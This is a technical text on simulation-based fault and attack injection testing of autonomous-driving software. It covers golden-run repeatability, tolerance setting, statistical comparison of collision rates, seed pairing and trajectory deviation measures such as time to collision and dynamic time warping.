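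The first point where two logs differ helps locate the cause. The cause is in the simulator if the sensor readings differ first, and in the driving software if the readings match but the commands differ. Osikowicz and colleagues found a difference within the first three sets of readings in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, so the cause was probably in how CARLA sets up a scenario rather than in the driving that followed.

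The tester then changes one thing at a time and measures the spread again. In tests by Chance and colleagues, giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs reduced the variance on a loaded computer but did not remove it. Tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the variance by about 2%, and Unreal's own settings for determinism made no significant difference. Reducing the load and stopping at collisions lowered the variance far more than any of these changes.

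Replaying recorded messages, as Huai and colleagues did, avoids the timing problem, but the plans no longer move the car. The tester can therefore see how an altered message changes a plan but not where the car would have ended up.

A shorter scenario may also repeat better. Valle and colleagues used *delta debugging*, which cuts parts out of a failing test and keeps each cut if the failure still occurs. One run could not establish whether the failure still occurred, so they ran each test 30 times by default. In the lift tests, the shortened versions reproduced the failure more often than the originals, presumably because unrelated random events had less time to interfere. This suggests that a golden run should not have a needlessly long settling-in period. If the simulator can save its state, the tester can let the traffic settle once and start every run from that saved state.

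The remaining variance has to be small compared with the effects the campaign is meant to detect. If some golden runs end in a collision and others do not, no tolerance will help, so the tester has to compare collision rates over many golden and attacked runs.

### The check before the attack starts

Every attacked run is a rerun of the golden run until the attack begins, so the tester can check repeatability without extra runs. In the delay campaign by Malik and colleagues, no attack began before 17.0 seconds, so each of the 11,250 attacked runs reran the golden run's first 17 seconds. The tester compares the golden and attacked logs up to the attack start time. If the simulator repeats exactly, these parts of the logs must be identical. Otherwise, the largest difference must stay within a tolerance calculated for the same period.

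A run that fails this check should stay out of the results until the tester has explained the mismatch. The pattern of the mismatch can help identify its cause. A constant offset from the first sample often means the logs are misaligned in time. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, a shift of one 0.05-second time step changes the logged position by 1.5 metres. A difference that appears during start-up and then grows suggests a wrong seed, setting or software version. If the logs agree until shortly before the planned start of the attack, the attack may have begun too early.

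Agreement within a tolerance is weaker evidence of repeatability than an exact match, because small differences can grow. In one CARLA scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues observed, a neighbouring car sometimes accelerated past the car under test, cut in and caused a severe collision. In other runs it stayed behind, and the collision was milder. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the neighbour's early path decided which happened. A tolerance check of the first few seconds could have passed both kinds of run.

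The check also misses side effects of the injection tool that begin together with the attack, so the tester still needs the zero-strength attack.

### Calculating a tolerance

Suppose a tester repeats the golden run many times and finds the band that contains 99% of the speeds at each time step. Flagging every attacked run that leaves this band would cause false alarms, because runs with no attack can leave it too. A 60-second run logged ten times per second has 600 time steps, and a run with no attack has a 1% chance of being outside the band at each one, so the expected number of steps outside is 600 × 0.01 = 6. These steps tend to cluster, because a car that is unusually fast at one moment is usually still fast a tenth of a second later, so some unattacked runs will never leave the band and others will spend dozens of steps outside it. If the tester checks the speed and position of four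 cars, the expected total rises to 8 × 6 = 48.

It is better to give each run a single score, its largest deviation from a fixed reference:

*M* = max over *t* of |*y*(*t*) − *g*(*t*)|

Here *g* is the log of the golden run and *y* is the log of the run to be scored. The tester makes 19 more golden runs, scores each in this way and takes the highest score as the tolerance. If nothing distinguishes a new run without an attack from those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run exceeds the tolerance with a probability of at most 1 in 20 (ties can only lower it). With *n* more golden runs, the probability is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires 99 of them.

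For example, suppose the 19 scores for a car's position range from 0.6 to 4.1 cm, so the tolerance is 4.1 cm. An attacked run with a score of 3 cm gives no evidence of an effect, although the attack may have had a small one. A score of 60 cm is well outside the tolerance, and simulation variance is unlikely to explain it.

The calculation assumes that the 20 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. Independent runs with the same settings under the same conditions meet this assumption. The assumption fails if the tester does the golden runs on an idle computer and the attacked runs twenty at a time on a busy one, because the load alone can increase the variance. The tester can easily guard against this by mixing the golden runs at random with the attacked runs in the same queue.

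The tester must choose a separate run in advance as the reference. Using the average of the 19 runs instead would make the tolerance too small, because an average tends to lie closer to the runs used to calculate it than to a new one. If the reference happens to be an unusual run, the 1-in-20 limit still holds, but all the scores will be larger and small effects will be harder to detect. To combine several signals, the tester can divide each by a scale fixed beforehand, such as 1 cm for position and 0.1 m/s for speed, and take the largest result.

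The limit applies to one new run, but campaigns contain thousands. If all 11,250 attacks in the delay campaign had been harmless and the simulator had not repeated exactly, up to about 560 of them could be expected to exceed a tolerance set from 19 golden runs. A tolerance set from 999 golden runs would reduce that to about 11. Repeating the attacked runs that only slightly exceed the tolerance takes less computing than 999 golden runs, and it should help separate real effects, which should usually recur, from chance results, which usually will not.

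## Using many golden runs and comparing rates

A tester needs a set of golden runs when the simulation variance stays large after every setting is fixed. The tester also needs one when varying the traffic on purpose, because a result from one arrangement of cars may not hold for another. SUMO's documentation lists several ways to vary traffic, including random routes, random departure times and random drift within the lane.

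The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) plots ten runs of one road network, each with a different seed, to show how much the seed alone can matter. The average speed starts at about 43 mph and settles near 30 mph, but the individual runs differ a good deal.

The tester uses a set of runs to measure how much the attack changes the distribution of outcomes, for example the share of runs that end in a collision or the typical distance to the nearest car.

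### Golden runs without failures

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.80 metres from the lane centre. Across 50 golden runs of a motorway scenario, Nvidia's driving software had a median distance of 16 metres from obstacles and 0.019 metres from the lane centre. In an urban scenario, Apollo's medians were 11.19 metres and 0.31 metres.

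The researchers then corrupted one output of the driving software at a time. For each output, they calculated the share of injected runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any golden run. For Apollo, this share was 46% for the steering angle, 43% for lane classification, 10% for obstacle classification and 7% for the throttle.

These percentages can include safe runs, so they are not hazard rates. Apollo's closest approach in the golden runs was 8.7 metres, so a run with a gap of 8 metres would count even though it was safe. Some runs would also count by chance. A new run without a fault has up to a 1-in-51 chance of scoring worse than all 50 golden runs on one measure, and up to about a 4% chance on at least one of the two. The steering result is far above 4%, but the throttle result is not.

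None of the 50 golden runs was hazardous, but the true hazard rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no hazard in 50 runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 6%, which matches the 3/*n* rule. The same study included 800 runs with graphics processor faults in each of three scenarios. None was hazardous, so the limit is about 0.4% per scenario. Lowering the golden-run limit to 1% would take about 300 golden runs with no hazards.

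This uncertainty matters once the attacked runs contain a few failures. Suppose 50 golden runs include no collision and 50 attacked runs include three. If the attack had no effect, the three collisions could equally well have occurred in any of the 100 runs. The probability that all three fall among the attacked ones is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) ≈ 12%

which is too high to blame the attack with any confidence. With five collisions, the probability is 2.8%. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. If the tester would also have reported a fall in collisions, the probabilities double, and it takes six collisions to get below 5%.

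Distances are more informative than collisions in small samples, because every run yields a distance and few yield a collision.

### Golden runs that contain collisions

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) used golden runs that often failed. They tested a neural network that drives using a camera picture and the car's speed. They made 30 golden runs in each of four configurations (two routes in each of two towns), then repeated them with four attacks that altered every camera picture before the network received it. One attack, Spatial Transformation, rotates and shifts the picture, and the others change its pixels. Each run ended when the car reached its destination, collided or ran out of time.

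| Attack | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial Transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 | None reached |

With 19 collisions in 120 golden runs, a tester can't attribute any particular collision under HopSkipJump to the attack. The rates are still comparable. The collision rate was *p*₀ = 15.8% in the golden runs and *p*₁ = 46.7% under HopSkipJump, a difference of 30.8 percentage points. With *n*₀ golden and *n*₁ attacked runs, the standard error of the difference is

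SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ )

which comes to 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 20 to 42 points. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the increase.

HopSkipJump's effect varied widely between configurations, which the average doesn't show. It added only one collision on the first route in Town01, but 11 to 13 in each of the other configurations. Calculating the difference within each configuration and then averaging gives the same 30.8 points with a narrower interval, from 21 to 40, because differences between the routes no longer add to the error.

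The runs attacked with HopSkipJump had 56 collisions, about 37 more than expected from the golden runs' collision rate. This difference is a net figure, so the attack may have caused more than 37 collisions and prevented a few that would otherwise have happened.

For Spatial Transformation, the difference is −0.8 points, with an interval from −10 to +8. Piazzesi and colleagues reasonably describe the driving as comparable to the golden runs, but 120 runs are too few to rule out a rise of several points in the collision rate.

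A tester who compares collision rates must keep the golden runs that ended in a collision. Discarding them would make the golden collision rate zero by construction, and Spatial Transformation would then seem to have caused all 18 collisions in its runs. Whether a reference with so many failures is acceptable is a separate judgement about safety.

A count of violations is misleading unless the tester divides it by the number of opportunities and also reports how the runs ended. The cars ignored slightly fewer red lights under NewtonFool than under HopSkipJump, but they also met far fewer, because more runs ended early in a collision. They ignored 69% of the lights they met under NewtonFool and 48% under HopSkipJump. Under the Basic Iterative Method, they ignored no lights because they crashed before reaching a light.

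Piazzesi and colleagues used the same seed throughout, so the vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places each time a configuration was repeated. Their 30 repeats therefore measure how much the outcome varies between runs with the same starting arrangement, under a few types of weather. More repeats with that seed would not show what the attack does in other traffic, which would require new seeds.

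### One golden set for 200 conditions

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared one large set of golden runs with runs containing many kinds of injected error. Their simulated car has to cross a street where five other vehicles have right of way. A "hallucination" is their term for a false perception, such as a vehicle that the software misses, detects in the wrong place or detects too late. They tested 20 such errors, each at five probabilities and in an intermittent and a permanent form, for a total of 200 conditions. About 50 runs per condition gave them 9,661 valid injected runs, which they compared with 8,695 valid golden runs.

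They analysed collisions with logistic regression, which estimates how a property of a run changes the odds of a collision. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the collision rate. With hallucinations switched on, the odds were 3.09 times as high (95% interval 2.51 to 3.85). The regression results imply collision rates of about 1.3% in the golden runs and 3.9% in the injected runs.

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the collision rates only when collisions are rare. Collisions were common with HopSkipJump, and the odds ratio was 4.7 although the collision rate was only 2.9 times as high.

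Regression is useful here because the runs for a single condition include so few collisions. At a collision rate of 1.3%, 50 runs contain less than one collision on average. Grouping conditions that share a property gives hundreds or thousands of runs to compare. Nascimento and colleagues found that a 25-degree error to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while errors to the left had no significant effect. However, each regression considered only one property, so it could not identify especially dangerous combinations.

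The overall odds ratio of 3.09 also depends on the mix of conditions. When the probability of a hallucination was 5%, the odds were the same as in the golden runs, and when it was 50%, they were 8.53 times as high. A campaign with more runs under the weak conditions would have had a lower overall ratio.

The results for distance are harder to accept. A linear regression put the average minimum distance to another vehicle at 8.62 metres in the golden runs and 1.60 metres less in the injected runs. In the permanent form, the reduction was 1.73 metres. In this form, one random draw at the start decided whether the run contained a hallucination. The five probabilities were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so only about 18% of these runs should have contained one. Even if the minimum distance had been zero in all of them, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres, which is less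 than the reported 1.73 metres.

Something besides the hallucinations therefore seems to have shortened the distances. The injection code may have slowed the control software, or the state of the computer may have changed between the golden and injected runs. A zero-strength attack would test whether the code had an effect, and mixing both kinds of run in one queue would guard against changes in the computer. The collision results fit the design better, since the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5%.

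Such explanations are now hard to check because the team did not archive each run's seed. Nobody can replay a collision, or repeat the run without the hallucination to see whether the car would have crossed safely.

The team also discarded every run in which the simulator crashed and repeated the condition until it had enough valid runs. This does no harm if simulator crashes are unrelated to the driving, but if an extreme manoeuvre can cause one, it removes some of the most dangerous cases. The first version of the paper mentions more than 19,000 simulations, of which 18,356 were valid, so the discarded runs may outnumber the 490 or so collisions that the regression implies.

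A tester can limit this problem by reporting the number of crashed runs for each condition and calculating the collision rate twice, first assuming that none of them would have ended in a collision and then that all of them would have. Suppose a condition has 50 valid runs with two collisions, plus ten crashed runs. The rate is 4% among the valid runs, but it could be anywhere from about 3% (2 of 60) to 20% (12 of 60) across all the runs.

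### Pairing runs by seed

A tester who keeps the seeds can use each one twice, for a golden run and for an attacked run, and calculate the difference within each pair. In an independent design, every run has its own seed. Both designs estimate the same average effect, but the uncertainty can differ greatly. For *n* golden and *n* attacked runs, the variance of the average difference is

Var = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / *n*

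where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without the attack, and ρ is the correlation between the two runs of a pair. In an independent design, ρ is zero.

Suppose the minimum distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres in both the golden and the attacked runs, and the tester makes 50 runs of each. With independent seeds, the standard error of the difference is √(8/50) = 0.40 metres. If the runs are paired by seed and have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to √(0.8/50) = 0.13 metres. An attack that shortens the distance by half a metre would then be easy to detect, whereas with independent seeds it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

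Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that if the two standard deviations are equal, *r* paired runs are worth *r*/(1 − ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. In a simulated economy run with and without a basic income, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. At 0.68, each paired run is worth about three independent runs. Pairing gains nothing when the correlation is zero and makes the estimate worse when it is negative.

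Pairing also helps when comparing collision rates. Suppose 10 of 100 golden runs and 18 of 100 attacked runs end in a collision. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is from −2 to +18 points, so the attack may have had no effect. Now suppose the runs are paired, and nine seeds lead to a collision in both runs, one only in the golden run, and nine only in the attacked run. If the attack had no effect, each of the ten seeds with a collision in only one run would be equally likely to have it in either run. The probability that nine or more of the ten would have it in the attacked run is then 11/1,024, or about 1%.

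These gains last only while the two runs of a pair stay correlated. The correlation often collapses soon after the runs first differ, because one extra random draw in one run can shift all its later draws (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*).

Their remedy, built for disease simulations, goes further than giving each part of the simulator its own sequence of random numbers. Each type of decision has a sequence, the program moves to a set position in it at every time step, and each simulated person has a fixed place in the resulting list of numbers. An extra draw for one person therefore doesn't change the numbers anyone else gets. For some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. A traffic simulator could do the same by tying each random number to a car, a decision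 and a time step.

Traffic can differ between an attacked run and its golden run even when both use the same random numbers. If an attack makes a car brake and miss a gap at a junction, the cars behind it will also be delayed. Those delays are real effects of the attack, but they may be large with one seed and absent with another, which lowers the correlation between paired runs. Pairing therefore tends to help more with outcomes soon after the attack than with those several minutes later. It also cannot remove variation caused by thread timing.

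If each pair of runs uses a different seed, the tester can estimate both standard deviations and the correlation from the pairs, as Sharma did, and calculate how precise the comparison would have been with independent runs. This seems to be enough to measure the benefit of shared random numbers, although *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) states that the only way is to repeat the runs without them. A pilot of 20 or 30 pairs should show whether the correlation is substantial.

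### How many golden runs to make

For independent runs, the number needed depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two collision rates at the usual 5% level, the tester needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

runs of each kind. Detecting a rise from 15.8% to 46.7%, as under HopSkipJump, takes about 32 golden and 32 attacked runs. A rise from 1.3% to 3.9%, as in the hallucination study, takes nearly 600 of each, even though the rate triples in both cases.

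When one golden set serves many conditions, it should be larger than the set for any single condition, because every comparison uses it. Suppose there are *k* conditions with *n* runs each and *m* golden runs. If the outcome varies equally in all of them, the variance of each comparison is σ²(1/*n* + 1/*m*). One more run per condition costs *k* runs, while one more golden run costs only one. For a fixed total of *kn* + *m* runs, the variance is lowest when

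*m* = *n*√*k*

For 200 conditions of 50 runs each, this gives 50 × √200, or about 707 golden runs. The rule comes from medical trials in which several treatments share a control group. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits it to Dunnett.

By this rule, Nascimento and colleagues made far more golden runs than they needed to compare individual conditions. With 50 runs per condition, increasing the golden set from 707 to 8,695 reduces the standard error of each comparison by only about 3%. If they had divided their 18,356 valid runs according to the rule, each condition would have had about 86 runs and the golden set about 1,212, and the standard error would have been about 22% lower. However, their main comparison was between all injected runs and all golden runs. For that comparison *k* is 1, so their nearly equal split is close to ideal.

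If the outcome's standard deviation differs between golden runs (σ₀) and attacked runs (σ₁), the golden set should contain *n*√*k* × σ₀/σ₁ runs. With collision rates of 1.3% in golden runs and 3.9% in attacked runs, this reduces the golden set from 707 runs to about 410, because collisions are rarer in golden runs and so their variance is smaller. Such a set would contain only five or six collisions, so a tester who also wants an accurate golden collision rate should do more golden runs.

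*Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) shows that the square-root rule generally fails when treatments join a trial partway through. Patients who joined the control group earlier may differ from later ones, and ignoring this can bias the analysis. The same problem arises if a tester adds attacks to a campaign after updating the simulator or moving to another computer, so it is safest to make new golden runs alongside the new attacks.

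Pairing can reduce the number of golden runs much further. If all 200 conditions use the same 50 seeds, 50 golden runs are enough to pair with every attacked run. With equal standard deviations, pairing gives a more precise comparison than 707 independent golden runs when the correlation between paired results exceeds about 0.46. However, the whole campaign then covers only 50 arrangements of traffic.

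In both designs, 200 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms if no condition had an effect. Testing each condition at 0.025% (5% divided by 200) keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. False alarms also tend to occur together, because a golden set with unusually few collisions makes all 200 conditions look worse. A practical compromise is to use the 5% level for a first screening, then repeat the conditions that stand out with new seeds and a new golden set.

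## Measuring how an attacked run departs from the golden run

A tolerance shows whether an attacked run departed from its golden run, and comparing rates shows whether the attack changed outcomes over many runs. To describe the departure itself, the tester needs measures with units, such as metres of lost gap or seconds of delay. The choice of measure matters because an attack can have a large effect on one and none on another.

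### A car that brakes half a second late

Suppose the golden car drives at 20 m/s, begins to brake at *t* = 0 and slows at a steady 4 m/s². It stops after 5 seconds and 50 metres. The attack delays the braking by 0.5 seconds and changes nothing else. The attacked car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and then needs the same 50 metres, so it stops after 5.5 seconds and 60 metres.

During the first half second only the golden car brakes, and the speed difference grows to 2 m/s. The difference stays at 2 m/s while both cars brake, then falls to zero as the attacked car comes to rest. The position difference keeps growing and ends at 10 metres.

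If the golden car stopped 12 metres short of an obstacle, the attacked car stops 2 metres short. If the golden car stopped 8 metres short, the attacked car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

| Measure | Golden car stops 12 m short | Golden car stops 8 m short |
|---|---|---|
| Largest speed difference | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Largest position difference | 10 m | 8.5 m |
| Smallest gap, golden and attacked | 12 m and 2 m | 8 m and 0 m |
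| Smallest time to collision, golden and attacked | 2.4 s and 1.0 s | 2.0 s and 0 s |
| Peak deceleration before any impact, golden and attacked | 4 m/s² and 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² and 4 m/s² |
| Speed at impact | No impact | 4 m/s |

The position difference and the loss of gap are both smaller in the run with the collision than in the near miss, because the obstacle stopped the car before they could grow. A tester who ranked runs by either measure would rate the collision as less severe. Collisions therefore need a separate record that includes the speed at impact.

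### Differences in speed and position

The score *M* from the tolerance calculation, the largest difference between the two logs at any moment, also measures deviation. It has the same unit as the signal, such as m/s for speed or metres for position. It captures short, sharp departures but not how long they last, so an attack that changed the speed by 2 m/s for a single sample would have the same *M* as the late braking.

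The root-mean-square difference takes duration into account:

*R* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*(*t*) − *g*(*t*))² )

where *y* is the log of the attacked run, *g* is the log of the golden run and *N* is the number of samples. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large ones more weight. From the start of braking until both cars have stopped, *R* is 1.9 m/s for speed and 5.9 metres for position.

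These values depend on how much of the log the tester includes. Over the 60 seconds after braking begins, *R* for speed drops to 0.57 m/s, because both cars are standing still for most of that time. *R* for position rises to 9.7 metres, because they are standing 10 metres apart. The tester should use the same window length for every attacked run and report that length with the result.

Both measures also discard the sign of the difference. A car that drives 2 m/s too slowly has the same *M* as one that drives 2 m/s too fast, so the largest positive and largest negative differences are worth storing separately.

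### Gaps, time to collision and braking

*M* and *R* take no account of what is around the car. The difference in smallest gap does:

Δ*G* = min over *t* of *G*ᵧ(*t*) − min over *t* of *G*₀(*t*)

*G*ᵧ and *G*₀ are the distances in metres to the nearest obstacle or road user in the attacked and golden runs. The two minima may occur at different times and involve different vehicles, so the log should identify the vehicle for each. In the example with a 12-metre margin, Δ*G* is −10 metres.

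The tester should measure the gap between the vehicles' surfaces. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which tested a car running Apollo against a pedestrian dummy, measured the distance between their centres instead. The car hit the dummy in a run where the smallest distance was 2.06 metres, but not in another where it was 1.58 metres. The car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so whether a given distance meant a collision depended on the direction from which the dummy approached.

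A gap also says nothing about speed, and 2 metres is ample in a car park but not on a motorway. Time to collision (TTC) combines the two. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to Hayward in 1972. In its simplest form, in seconds, it is

TTC(*t*) = gap / closing speed

and it is infinite when the gap is not shrinking. For a car that brakes steadily at *b* from a high enough speed and stops *m* metres short of a stationary obstacle, the smallest TTC is √(2*m*/*b*). With a margin of 12 metres, this gives 2.4 seconds in the golden run and 1.0 second in the attacked one.

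The simple formula assumes that both road users keep their present speeds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines TTC more generally as the shortest time until two road users meet according to a chosen model of their motion, or infinity if the predicted paths never meet. A model that assumes constant deceleration correctly predicts that each car will stop in time, so TTC becomes infinite as soon as the car brakes. The smallest TTC then occurs just before braking, and is 3.1 seconds in the golden run and 2.6 in the attacked one. Two testers could therefore correctly report different minimums for the same attacked run, 1.0 seconds with the simple formula and 2.6 with constant deceleration.

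TTC does not capture the common danger of following too closely at a matched speed. If two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 1 metre, the following car's TTC is infinite. Infinite values are also awkward to subtract, but the tester can compare 1/TTC instead, which is zero when the speeds match.

The smallest TTC describes a single moment, so the tester can also add up the time the car spends with a TTC below a chosen value. In the 12-metre case, the attacked car spends 2.2 seconds with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and the golden car spends none.

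A related measure, time to brake, is the time left before the car must begin braking to avoid a collision. If the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², then in the golden run with the 12-metre margin it starts to brake 0.6 seconds before it has to, because it covers 12 metres in that time. With the 8-metre margin, it starts only 0.4 seconds before it has to. The attack takes away half a second of this time, so the first case ends in a near miss and the second in a collision.

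Peak deceleration is the same in both runs, so a tester who relied on it alone would conclude that the attack had no effect. This measure becomes useful when the driving software brakes harder to make up for the attack. Suppose the attacked car brakes late but at 5 m/s². It then stops in 40 metres, exactly where the golden car did. The smallest gap is unchanged, but peak deceleration is 1 m/s² higher. Using both measures would reveal the attack in both versions of the example.

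Peak deceleration should be calculated only from data recorded before any impact. If a car hits an obstacle at 4 m/s and is stationary in the next log sample, 0.1 seconds later, the impact will appear as braking of 40 m/s².

### Time to the first deviation and the first violation

The time to first deviation is the time from the start of the attack until the difference first exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a delay attack starts 2 seconds before the golden car brakes, the log has a sample every 0.1 seconds, and the tolerance for speed is 0.1 m/s. The first deviation appears 2.1 seconds after the attack starts. The attack had nothing to delay for the first 2 seconds, so this figure reflects the timing of the scenario more than how quickly the attack takes effect.

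The time to first violation is measured from the start of the attack to the first breach of a safety requirement. If the car must stay at least 3 metres from the obstacle, the attacked car in the 12-metre case breaks that rule 6.8 seconds after the attack starts. A safeguard that reacted to the first deviation would have 4.7 seconds to act before the breach. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) use a similar measure in *AVFI*, called time to traffic violation, and consider a longer time better because it gives the system more time to detect and correct the error.

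If a run ends without a violation, the tester should record that none occurred within the observed time. Entering the run's length as the time to violation would count a safe run as one with a late violation, and leaving the run out would make the average time to violation too short.

Neither measure describes what happens afterwards. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) compares faulty runs with a fault-free one. With a delayed signal from the accelerator pedal, the system coped during the first 120 seconds, but the engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. With two other faults combined, the vehicle misbehaved from 170 to 300 seconds, except for a brief recovery between 190 and 230. The total time outside the tolerance and the number of separate periods outside it would record such a relapse.

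### Aligning the two runs

All the differences above are between the cars at the same clock time. If an attack only delays a signal by τ seconds, the difference is roughly τ times the signal's rate of change. In the example, the 0.5-second delay gives a difference of 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s in speed and 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres in position.

The same rule shows a weakness of clock time. A car that otherwise drives perfectly but passes every point on a motorway 0.5 seconds late at 30 m/s is always 15 metres behind its golden position. Aoshima and Servin (2023), in *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain*, point out that a slight delay adds to the error along the whole remaining path. Clock time is still the right choice for gaps and collisions, because two vehicles collide only if they are in the same place at the same time.

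The tester can also align the runs by road position and compare the cars as they pass the same point. *Personalized Prediction of Vehicle Energy Consumption based on Participatory Sensing* (2016) compares drivers this way by plotting speed against distance travelled. In the braking example, the attack looks far worse than it does with clock time, because the attacked car is still travelling at 8.9 m/s at the point where the golden car stops. The golden car never drove the last 10 metres of the attacked car's path, so the tester has to report them separately.

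Aligning the runs by road position works well for comparing them at a fixed place, such as the car's speed at a pedestrian crossing or its distance from the lane centre in a bend. But it doesn't show how long the car waits, because a car that stands at a junction for 30 seconds produces the same plot of speed against position as one that stands there for 3.

A third method, *dynamic time warping* (DTW), stretches parts of either log until the two match as closely as possible. For samples *y*₁, *y*₂, … of the attacked run and *g*₁, *g*₂, … of the golden run, it fills in a table:

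*C*(*i*, *j*) = |*y*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ| + min{ *C*(*i*−1, *j*), *C*(*i*, *j*−1), *C*(*i*−1, *j*−1) }

Each entry is the smallest total distance for matching the first *i* samples of one log with the first *j* of the other. The three options in the brackets let the match advance one log, the other, or both. The final entry is the DTW distance, which testers often divide by the number of samples.

In the braking example, the DTW distance between the two cars' speeds is exactly zero. DTW matches the golden car's first sample, at 20 m/s, with every sample from the half second before the attacked car brakes. After that, the two logs contain the same speeds in the same order. In the 8-metre case, the speed comparison would therefore show no difference up to the moment of impact, even though the attack causes a collision. DTW applied to positions does show the late braking, because stretching the time axis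 does not change where each car stops.

Researchers generally use DTW when differences in timing are a nuisance. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses it to compare how cars follow a leader when the leaders drove slightly differently. The paper interprets a value of zero as identical trajectories, but this is too strong because the speeds in the braking example also score zero. Aoshima and Servin likewise value DTW because it penalises a time shift much less than a direct comparison does. This same property is a reason to avoid DTW when testing a delay attack.

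The *Skorokhod distance* also allows one log to shift in time but counts the shift as part of the result. Each possible retiming has a largest time shift and a largest remaining difference. The distance is the larger of these two values, for the retiming that makes it smallest. For the speeds in the example it is 0.4, because a shift of 0.4 seconds leaves a difference of 0.4 m/s. The distance mixes units, so its size depends on how many metres, or metres per second, the tester treats as equal to one second.

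*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calculated the Skorokhod and DTW distances between simulations repeated with identical settings. The average Skorokhod distance ranged from 1.11 to 3.67 and the average DTW distance from 0.17 to 0.37. The Skorokhod distances are larger mostly because they measure the difference at the worst moment, while the DTW distances average it over the whole run.

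For an attack that may cause a delay, a simpler method is to shift the whole golden log by various amounts and find the shift that gives the smallest *R*. In the braking example, a shift of 0.5 seconds reduces *R* for speed to zero, so the tester can report a delay of 0.5 seconds and no other change in speed. A tester who still needs DTW can limit how far it may stretch the logs. In this example, a limit of 0.2 seconds would leave a speed difference of 1.2 m/s during braking.

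### Why late differences can mislead

In the braking example, the position difference stops growing when the cars stop. In traffic, a small difference can become much larger. Suppose the car reaches a junction and joins the main road only if the next vehicle is at least 4 seconds away. The golden car has 4.2 seconds and pulls out. The attacked car arrives half a second later, has only 3.7 seconds, and waits another 12 seconds for a long enough gap. Once both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, they are about 190 metres apart. If the attack had delayed the car by only 0.1 seconds, the car would have pulled out too, and the difference would have been 1.5 metres.

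The attacked car's wait at the junction is an effect of the attack, but its length depends on the seed. After the junction, the car has different vehicles around it than in the golden run, so every later difference between the runs partly reflects which vehicles happened to be nearby.

Driving software can add similar tipping points. In the tests with the pedestrian dummy, the most common cause of unsafe behaviour was that Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. When a planner alternates like this, a difference of a few centimetres may determine which option it ends up taking.

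Even without such jumps, differences may grow in proportion to their size. If a difference doubles every 2 seconds, 1 centimetre becomes about 10 metres in 20 seconds. An attack with ten times the initial effect reaches 10 metres only 6.6 seconds sooner. Eventually both differences level off at the size of ordinary variation in the traffic, and testers can no longer use them to tell which attack was stronger.

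A tiny numerical error can send a simulation down a different but physically correct path, so Aoshima and Servin recommend looking at how fast the runs first separate rather than how far apart they end up. The same advice applies to attacks. The tester can measure the deviation from the start of the attack until the first decision that differs between the runs, such as a lane change or a car pulling out. For later outcomes, comparing rates over many runs is more reliable.

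As a check, the tester can repeat the golden run but move the car by 1 centimetre at the attack start time. If this harmless change causes late differences as large as those in the attacked run, the size of the attacked run's late differences is not evidence that the attack was strong. The problem remains even if the simulator repeats runs exactly, because it will reproduce the same lucky or unlucky encounter every time.

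### Errors inside the driving software

Many attacks target one component, such as the neural network that detects objects in camera images. A component-level measure describes that component's errors, such as the share of images in which it misses a stop sign. A system-level measure describes the driving, such as whether the car stops at the line.

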